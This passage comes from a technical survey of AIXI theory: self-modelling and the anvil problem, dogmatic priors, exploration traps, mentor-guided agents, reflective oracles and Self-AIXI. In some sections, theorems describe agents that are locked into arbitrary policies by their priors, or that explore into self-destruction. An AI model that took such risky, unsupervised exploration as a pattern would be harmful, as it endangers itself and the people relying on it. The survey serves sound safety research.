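Wyeth objects that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, without having to encode them. They do, but a program that simulates the physical world must still specify where the actions enter it, and Christiano's 10,000 bits are for specifying that. Receiving the actions as input matters more if the simulated physics can't reproduce them. This is true for AIXI itself, because AIXI is incomputable and no program in its class can simulate it. The physical model loses weight whenever the percepts reveal an action it failed to predict, and the control model should overtake it once those losses total about 10,000 bits.

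An approximation is computable, so the physical model can be exactly right about it. But the approximation doesn't have time to simulate itself in full, so it can check only a few of the outputs that the physical model predicts. If it treats every unchecked bit as a coin flip, the physical model loses one bit each time and falls behind after about 10,000 unchecked bits. If it instead gives even a 1% probability to the model being right about all of them, the model loses less than 7 bits in total and stays far ahead. Christiano thinks a sane reasoner would take the second approach, especially if it could observe its own hardware. The agent would then behave well only as long as it failed to realise something, and he considers that a fragile basis for a design.

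One reader suggested that the strange programs cancel out, because for every program that rewards a string there is another that punishes it. But the cancellation would have to be nearly perfect, since a remainder of one part in $10^{30}$ of the strange programs' weight would still vastly outweigh the control model. It may not be that close, because a reward and a punishment needn't take equally many bits to write on a given UTM. Wyeth also expects the strange programs to cancel, but he gives no calculation. These replies don't defeat Christiano's argument in his own set-up, at least for an approximation good enough to trust what physics predicts about its own chip. People who believe that physics determines everything they do still look before they cross the road, so the argument has no obvious human counterpart.

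### How people avoid anvils

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter's reason is that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Wyeth says that Hutter also expects an agent with a camera to form a model of its own hardware by watching what it does, as a person sees their own hand holding a pen. The model might leave out only the part that produces the actions.

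Bensinger cites human survival as evidence for his view. Adults don't drop anvils on their heads, and he thinks one reason may be that they represent themselves as part of the physical world. The statistician replied that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that kind of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them. People might be safe because they have a better theory of themselves, because they are born with aversions such as pain, or because others protect and teach them.

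People who can't feel pain show how much an inborn aversion to it helps the rest of us avoid injury. In 2006, the geneticist James Cox and colleagues described six members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain because of mutations in a gene that pain-sensing nerves need. All six had normal intelligence, but they had injured their lips or tongue in early childhood by biting themselves, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections. The study began with a boy from the same region who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

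These children came to serious harm despite whatever theory they had of themselves. But the older ones had learned which actions ought to hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain, reached her sixties before doctors discovered why, although she had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning. So learning can do some of what pain does. There are few such cases, though, and doctors are more likely to hear of people who get hurt.

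Even caution about heights is partly learned. In the 1990s, the psychologist Karen Adolph placed infants at the top of adjustable slopes. Those who had just begun to crawl went headfirst down slopes far too steep for them, and an experimenter caught them. After some weeks of crawling they judged the slopes well, but when they began to walk they made the same mistakes. They could learn from these mistakes because an adult was there to catch them, the kind of supervision Wyeth recommends for AIXI.

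Children develop most of this caution before they understand death. In a 1984 review of the research, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children learn between the ages of five and seven that death is irreversible, ends all bodily functions and happens to everyone. In 2003, Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons found that preschool children understood death better after lessons on how the organs keep the body alive. A four-year-old who thinks the dead can come back still keeps away from a hot stove, because touching it hurts and parents shout at children who go near it.

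Many adults never give up dualism. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 83% of American adults said that people have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. The psychologist Jesse Bering asked students about the mind of a man who had just died in a car crash. Even among students who believed that consciousness ends at death, about a third of the answers implied that the man still had emotions, desires or knowledge. Dualist thinking may not be universal, since Clark Barrett and colleagues reported in 2021 that most answers in six varied societies were not dualist. But people who believe in a soul don't seem much more careless with their bodies. As a commenter on Bensinger's post noted, religious people wear helmets and go to hospital when ill.

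People therefore avoid anvils mainly because of inborn aversions, protection by adults and, later, what others teach them. They develop a correct theory of themselves late, if at all, and most everyday caution doesn't depend on it. This supports Hutter's position on anvils, provided that AIXI also gets pain signals, supervision and a record of what people know.

A theory of oneself matters more for dangers that cause no pain. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and hardly anyone learns about it from experience. People install detectors because they have heard what it did to others and assume that their own bodies work the same way. AIXI could use similar reports about robots to protect its camera and arm. But if the reports described a fault that only made robots choose badly, AIXI would still plan as if its own later choices would be the best ones. A person warned that a drug impairs judgement,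 by contrast, can hand over the car keys before taking it.

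## 2015 to 2021: priors that stop the agent from learning

Part of the dispute over anvils was about which programs are short, and that depends on the choice of UTM. In 2003, Hutter treated this choice as a minor matter, which is correct for prediction. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice can determine nearly everything an agent does.

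### Why a bad UTM does more harm to an agent than to a forecaster

Suppose two forecasters use different UTMs, and a 100-bit interpreter lets the second machine run the first machine's programs. Every hypothesis is then at most 100 bits longer for the second forecaster, so Solomonoff's bound on its total squared error over an infinite sequence rises by at most about 35. The second forecaster may predict badly at first, but observations keep arriving whatever it believes, and each one lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it poorly.

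An agent's observations depend on its actions. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets no evidence about the right one, so hypotheses that differ only about the right lever keep the relative weights that the UTM gave them. If those weights make the right lever look bad, the agent never gets the percepts that could change them.

For example, suppose an agent is in a room where it gets a reward of 0.5 per turn. A door leads to another room and locks behind anyone who goes through. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the next room giving a reward of 0 per turn forever, and 0.4 to it giving 1 per turn forever. The expected reward per turn is 0.5 for staying and 0.4 for leaving, so the agent stays. It learns nothing about the next room by staying, so it repeats the same calculation every turn and never leaves. If the next room in fact gives 1 per turn, the agent misses half the available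 reward forever, even though it predicts the rewards in its own room perfectly.

The lock is essential. Suppose the agent could come back after one turn, and each turn's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. On the scale where staying is worth 0.5, a look next door is worth

$$0.4\cdot 1+0.6\cdot 0.5\,\gamma=0.4+0.3\,\gamma,$$

which is more than 0.5 whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. Any reasonably patient agent would look.

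With the lock, a tiny change of UTM can reverse the decision. If the program for the good room were one bit shorter, its weight would double, the probability of the good room would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57, and the agent would go through the door and never return, instead of staying forever. One bit changes Solomonoff's error bound by only about 0.35.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter generalized this kind of example into a theorem. For any computable policy, even one as silly as "always press the left button", there is a UTM on which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny reward.

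The proof builds an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original mixture of hypotheses predicts, as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Because the policy is computable, this environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

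With $\varepsilon=0.01$, normalizing the weights gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99%. An obedient agent sees the same percepts under both hypotheses, so this probability never changes. Deviating brings a reward only if the agent isn't in the punishing environment, and rewards are at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, just under 0.01. The expected value of obeying is the policy's expected value under the original mixture, so AIXI obeys as long as that is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology out of fear of hell.

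It is hard to say what is bizarre about such a UTM, and so to justify excluding it. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run the original machine's programs with about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Using it would make little difference to a forecaster, whose error bound would rise by about 2.4. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the original machine needs a description of the policy, and "always press the left button" has a short description. A rule that two acceptable UTMs must have short interpreters for each other would therefore allow some dogmatic machines. Leike and Hutter add that any such rule only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller had tried to find a natural weighting of UTMs based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that the weighting he was looking for doesn't exist.

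A dogmatic AIXI can fail at very easy tasks. For example, if it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, its prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure in the prediction game, because the threat of later punishment doesn't deter it. Leike and Hutter name one other notable exception, an agent that looks further and further ahead and considers only worlds where it can get from any state to any other. This restriction rules out permanent punishment, and the agent's performance approaches the optimum.

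The original proof requires AIXI's mixture to be one of its own hypotheses, because the punishing environment imitates the mixture. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), removes this requirement. It pairs every environment in the class with a punishing version that behaves identically as long as the agent obeys, and gives that version a much higher prior probability than the original.

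Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ turns and two possible actions. The prior's UTM first reads $m$ random bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to flip before passing them to the environment program. The program receives a random string whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This result is less troubling because every program on that machine is longer than $m$ bits, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural, and because the theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer than $m$ turns.

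### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had proposed Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one of doing nothing, meets this requirement when the class includes all computable environments. A policy and any rival that might dominate it must choose different actions at some point in some history. A computable environment can lead both to that point, then give a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the first policy.

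The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence also fails as an objective standard, because AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when the measure uses AIXI's own universal Turing machine (UTM). Some computable policies score close to the lowest possible value under that UTM, and an AIXI with a different UTM will follow one of them if its prior is suitably dogmatic.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the UTM used to score it. For example, there is an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. If the scoring UTM gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With another UTM, a policy of doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no nontrivial,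 non-subjective optimality result for it remains.

These theorems use hostile UTMs, but choosing a better one can't completely solve the problem. Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment, AIXI's average shortfall from the best achievable value would shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* disproved this and extended the result to any fixed prior. AIXI falls short because it eventually stops exploring.

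*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens without any threat of hell. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until an unknown turn $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward above 0, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to its reward becoming 1 on turn $i$. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

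At the start, trying action 1 once and then acting on the result is worth $0.25+0.75\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5=0.5875$, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 on turn 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103. One more try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455,$$

so the agent gives up for good. If action 1 starts paying on turn 150, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time. Each try costs only one turn's reward, but the agent cares too little about the distant future to keep paying for tries that will probably fail.

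### Agents that never stop exploring

AIXI lacks asymptotic optimality. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every computable environment, while the weak version only requires this of the average shortfall. The guarantee doesn't depend on the UTM, because the agent explores enough to correct any starting bias. BayesExp has the weak version. It acts like AIXI most of the time but explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that has it if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper leaves open whether an agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal.

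Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal, because it can do no better from there. Leike and Hutter noted that this makes the standard doubtful, and that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. If a recognisable situation keeps coming up, the agent will carry out every plan that a computer could follow in that situation, and will do so infinitely often.

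Suppose instead that it gave up after 50 attempts. Some computable environment matches the true one up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it would give up in that environment too and miss the reward. Its shortfall there would never shrink, which contradicts the guarantee. The argument applies only if the true environment doesn't already let the agent get close to the maximum reward forever, because then the agent would have no reason to look for anything better.

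An agent that tries everything will also try whatever would destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't reach any dangerous state has also lost most of its other abilities. They mention that psychiatric hospitals regard even pens as dangerous. For weakly optimal agents they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for destruction may still arise, but more and more rarely.

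The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so an agent that explores less and less might do useful work for a very long time first. But the agent's guarantee also applies only in the long run, so anyone who values that guarantee can't dismiss the theorem because the disaster may be far off.

Cohen and two colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. AIXI would not jump either if it judged the odds as he did. They think their theorem makes it seem reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

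They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor's actions and their results. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee ends up doing at least as well as the mentor. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

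### Simulations in small mazes

Until 2017, researchers had studied most of AIXI's variants only in theory. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter then tested several of them in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 each turn. The agent lost 1 point for each turn on an empty tile and 10 for walking into a wall. It could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it had to step onto the dispenser to find it. In most experiments the agents planned six moves ahead, using 600 simulated futures per move, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 runs.

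The agents had much smaller hypothesis classes than AIXI and a uniform prior instead of Solomonoff's. In one version, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the other, it was unsure what each tile contained.

| Agent | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI variant | Highest expected reward over all remaining hypotheses | Stopped exploring at about turn 150 with either class |
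| Thompson sampling | Draws one hypothesis at random, by its probability, and acts on it for a while | Lower and less reliable reward than the AIXI variant |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Greatest expected reduction in its uncertainty | In one run, saw over 90% of the maze by turn 440 and ignored the dispenser |
| Minimum description length agent | Acts on the simplest hypothesis that fits | Beat the AIXI variant when the dispenser always paid |

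An agent that has found the only dispenser has nothing more to look for, so stopping at turn 150 isn't a mistake in itself. The AIXI variant did better with the larger class, which gave it more to learn and so more reason to explore. In a larger maze with several dispensers, the variant settled for a poor one and never found a better one. We would expect this failure from Orseau's theorem, but the evidence for it here is a single illustrated run.

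Thompson sampling scored lower than the AIXI variant even though it is weakly asymptotically optimal and AIXI isn't, so an asymptotic guarantee is a poor guide to performance over a few hundred turns. Aslanides and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the set-up. If Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six moves away, it couldn't plan a route there. With a horizon of ten moves and equal computing time, it came closer to the AIXI variant. None of the mazes contained a trap, and none of the agents had a dogmatic prior, so the experiments tested neither of the dangers that the theorems describe.

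Cohen and colleagues added traps in a later version of the same software. Each tile had a 20% chance of holding one, and an agent that stepped into it lost 30 points on every later turn. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee did better than all three and its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of turns. The comparison didn't include plain AIXI, so it doesn't show whether AIXI's caution would protect it.

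### Whether refusing the gamble is a mistake

Wyeth thinks the dogmatic prior is a natural result that does the theory no harm, though some readers took it as the end of the AIXI research programme. A concept may be simple in one language and complicated in another, so any choice of UTM builds in some knowledge about the world. An agent that declines a gamble because it judges the risk too high is behaving correctly given its beliefs, and its on-policy predictions still converge to the truth. If its operators want to correct its other beliefs, they can give it a suitable history of actions and percepts as data, so that it doesn't have to take the risk itself.

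The first part of this defence holds for the agent at the locked door. A person with the same probabilities and the same goal would also stay, and following a rule to go through regardless would ruin them whenever the next room was the bad one. The loss comes from the probability of 0.6, which the agent cannot correct by reasoning.

The second part works well against the simplest dogma. A single recorded deviation that the agent survived with a positive reward rules out the environment that punishes every deviation, but not one that starts punishing deviations on turn 1,001. Specifying that turn takes roughly ten more bits, so on an ordinary UTM this hypothesis starts out about a thousand times less probable than it would be without the delay. On a UTM designed with the record in mind, the delayed hypothesis could still dominate. Operators can therefore correct a known bias, as long as nobody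 has chosen the UTM to resist them. Wyeth regards a more elaborate argument, about hypothetical simulators who exploit the Solomonoff prior, as another case of bad priors preventing exploration.

His defence is weakest in the highest-stakes cases. He is right that the agent shouldn't act against its own estimates, but the dogmatic AIXI assigns a 99% probability to hell without having seen any sign of it. Someone who refused to leave the house on such grounds would be consistent, but their fear would still seem unreasonable.

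### People who never test their fears

People sometimes live like this, and psychologists have produced the effect in the laboratory. In 2009, Peter Lovibond and colleagues taught volunteers that a signal on a screen meant an electric shock was coming and that pressing a button would prevent it. The experimenters then stopped giving shocks after the signal. Volunteers who had no button soon stopped expecting a shock. Those who still had the button kept pressing it. When the experimenters later took it away, these volunteers still expected a shock, and their skin still showed signs of fear. Pressing the button had seemed to work because no shock followed, so they never learned that the shocks had stopped.

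Pressing the button was sensible for anyone who thought a shock at all likely. An AIXI agent with the same beliefs would also have pressed it and kept the same false belief for the same reason.

The effect also occurs without electric shocks. In 2004, Russell Fazio and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they decided whether to eat beans that either gained or lost them points. Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. They could discover that they were wrong about a bean only by eating it, so they kept avoiding good beans that they believed were bad. When the game revealed every bean's value whether or not the player ate it, the difference largely disappeared. This is a small-scale version of Wyeth's remedy. Therapists use a similar remedy for phobias when they persuade a patient to face the feared situation without the usual precautions.

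Ordinary adults don't escape the problem by reasoning better than AIXI. Children may escape it more often, because they explore more. Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik reported in 2022 that in a game where early losses could discourage players from trying a whole group of objects, children aged four to seven tried more of them than adults did and learned the true rule better. Children can take these risks because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Mentee's arrangement is similar, except that parents don't usually control the child's actions directly.

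Evolution also gives people a better prior than an arbitrary UTM would. In 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-reared monkeys edited films of other monkeys that seemed to panic at a toy snake or at flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snake but not the flowers, though they had no experience of either. In Bayesian terms, "snakes are dangerous" started with a much higher probability than "flowers are dangerous", so one film was enough to make the monkeys fear snakes.

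Culture can do the same for things too recent or too local for evolution. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Cooks who skipped most of the steps would still remove the bitter taste and feel fine, and the slow poisoning would show only years later. A cook who trusted her own experience would therefore drop the extra work. Cooks stay healthy by doing as their mothers did and being afraid to do otherwise, an attitude very close to a dogmatic prior.

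Her dogma is better than a random one because many people have in effect tested it. Families that prepared the root badly were sick more often, and others were less likely to copy them. The testing is imperfect, and a pointless taboo can last for centuries if nobody dares to break it. The testing also requires a population in which people start with different beliefs, take different risks and imitate those who survive, whereas AIXI has one prior and one life.

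As with the fear of heights, a designer could give AIXI all this through its record and its UTM, and nobody has shown that AIXI would then do worse than a person. But the designer would need to know which fears to build in, and the formalism doesn't specify them.

### Bayesian optimality as a standard

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that people who start with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. This is true when everyone sees the same evidence and nobody has ruled out the truth. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that it can fail when agents choose what to observe. Two AIXIs with different UTMs could operate in identical environments forever, behave quite differently, and each be right about everything it observes.

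A Bayes-optimal policy therefore makes the best use of a given prior. An agent should still follow such a policy, since it has no other beliefs to act on. But Bayes-optimality is a poor way to rank agents, because a suitable UTM can put almost any policy near the top. So anyone who claims that AIXI would win or lose in some situation has to say which UTM it uses or show that the choice doesn't matter there.

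An asymptotically optimal agent avoids this dependence, but it has to take every possible risk. Cohen and colleagues know of no formal guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor and doesn't doom the agent. Mentee's guarantee doesn't depend on the UTM in the long run, but if the mentor never opens the locked door, Mentee may never learn what is behind it either.

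## 2012 to 2025: versions of AIXI that model themselves

Changing the UTM changes the weight AIXI gives each hypothesis, but it can't add hypotheses to the class. A world that contains AIXI itself, or a second AIXI, lies outside the class, so AIXI gives it probability zero whichever UTM it uses. Several of AIXI's failures stem from this omission, and since 2012 researchers have tried to fix it while keeping the Bayesian framework.

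### The grain-of-truth problem

Economists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and maximises expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer said that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

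The condition is hard to meet because the other players also choose best responses to their own priors. The set of strategies the players consider possible must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Finding a large set with this property is the grain-of-truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose the payoffs are those of the game against a copy, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If a player is sure that the other will first defect in round 10, defecting in round 9 brings 5 + 9 = 14, where the 9 comes from mutual defection afterwards. Waiting one more round brings 3 + 9 = 12. The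 best reply is therefore to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. A player who is unsure of the round still has a best reply of this form.

The set is no longer sufficient once a sensible strategy, tit for tat, is added. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the opponent may be playing it, a player who has just defected can gain by cooperating for two rounds to see whether the opponent cooperates in return, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. AIXI is an extreme example of a problem that Leike and colleagues describe. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, so enlarging the set of environments tends to make it harder to include the agent's own behaviour.

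Even with unlimited computing power, two agents can't always predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly, because one of them would foresee its own loss and show the other side of its coin instead.

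People avoid the regress by stopping after a few steps. In 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked groups of students to name a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned without limit and expected the others to do the same, they would all name 0. The average was about 37, and many answers fitted only one or two steps of reasoning. Someone who reasons two steps ahead and assumes that everyone else reasons one has left people like themselves out of their hypothesis class. People therefore often lack a grain of truth too, and they cope because the others also stop early.

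### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program $T$, which may flip coins, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

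A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts shows why randomness is needed. The program queries the oracle on whether the program's own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
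| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle has to answer this query by flipping a fair coin. With a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rule for all programs and thresholds at once.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

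$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If the utilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the oracle says yes, and the agent takes action 1. The calculation may involve other agents of the same kind, but each of them only makes a query of its own, so nothing gets caught in a loop. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise, which makes the agent's action random as well.

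In matching pennies, the oracle has to make both players choose heads half the time, because any other answer would give one of them a reason to switch. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

Skilled people can come close to such an equilibrium. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders analysed serves in professional tennis, where the server gains by surprising the receiver. Serves to the left and to the right won about equally often, as the equilibrium requires. However, the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

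An agent with the oracle still defects against a copy of itself in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. These agents follow causal decision theory, so each treats the copy's move as fixed, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

### Reflective AIXI and its equilibria

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI gave AIXI a new hypothesis class, made up of programs that can consult one fixed reflective oracle. The agent's own calculation is such a program, so when reflective AIXI meets a second reflective AIXI, the true environment has a positive prior probability. The agent's forecasts therefore converge to the truth for the actions it actually takes.

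Leike and colleagues then showed how to approximate such an oracle. Their algorithm numbers all possible queries. At stage $k$, it assigns rough answers to the first $k$ queries and runs the programs in them for $k$ steps to check that the answers don't break the rule. It then refines the answers and adds another query. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back and tries different answers. Each stage has only finitely many rough answers to try, so the algorithm eventually stops revising the answers from that stage, though nobody can tell when it has stopped.

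The oracle is therefore limit computable, and so are optimal policies for computable environments that contain several such agents. The original AIXI is known to be limit computable only within a margin of error. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own thinking. Reflective AIXI also still treats its own actions as free input. It can represent an anvil falling on another reflective AIXI, including what that machine was computing, but it plans as if its own later choices will be the best ones.

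Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first agent repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could do so by learning the first's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it from changing how it plays, so they never reach an equilibrium.

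Agents that use Thompson sampling, which act on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, avoid this problem. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that each such agent is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. But these agents take some actions that don't maximise expected reward under their own beliefs. So the proven solution for unknown games gives up part of the Bayesian framework, and it brings back the risk that an agent will fall into a trap by continuing to explore.

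*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary Bayesian maximisers are enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. It constructs a prior over strategies that gives some weight to every strategy in a class and itself belongs to that class. Players with this prior eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had said that this follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues object that it gave no proof and wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players with the new prior come close to flipping fair coins if they care little about later rounds, even though a Bayesian player always has a non-random best action.

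This seems to contradict some older impossibility theorems. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young imagined adding a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies. Two actions would then almost never be exactly equal in value, so a rational player would never randomise. The players would also have to mispredict each other, since anyone who could predict a deterministic opponent would exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that Foster and Young's random amounts can be any real number, which their own countable class doesn't allow. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is sound, but it means the equilibrium depends on exact ties that the oracle creates.

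John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no set of strategies can satisfy a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that for any random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one is fairly likely to take. The oracle's class breaks this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program number $t$. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so each takes at least one action that this strategy would never take.

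### Which oracle to use

The harder objection is that no single reflective oracle is the natural one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, and by Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem each has its own oracle. An agent with the oracle for keeping left would keep left before it had ever seen another car.

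Two agents with different oracles may lose the grain of truth again. Each agent's class contains only programs that consult its own oracle, which excludes the other agent. The drivers could still learn each other's habits, because "always keep right" needs no oracle, but in a more complicated game each agent may assign probability zero to the other's behaviour.

The choice of oracle matters more than the choice of UTM, because changing the oracle can change the hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. Distributions that are computable without an oracle are in the hypothesis class for every reflective oracle, but it is not known whether any others are.

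Wyeth and colleagues say they find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. Drivers in the same country all learn from traffic laws and experience to expect others to keep to one side, but the theory includes no process by which agents would come to share an oracle.

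### Self-AIXI and space-time embedded agents

An agent that only has to predict itself can use its own oracle, so the objection has less force there. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture over policies it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes each candidate policy as gaining or losing weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions. Each turn, Self-AIXI calculates how much reward it can expect from each action if it then behaves as the second mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest value.

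Suppose an agent can either collect 6 points outside a room or go in and press one of two buttons. It knows which button gives 10 points and which gives none. AIXI assumes it will press the right button, so it values going in at 10. If Self-AIXI's mixture predicts that it will press either button with equal probability, Self-AIXI values going in at 5 and stays outside. If it went in, it would press the right button, because it would then compare 10 with 0. But as long as it stays outside, it gets no direct evidence of this, so it may underestimate itself forever.

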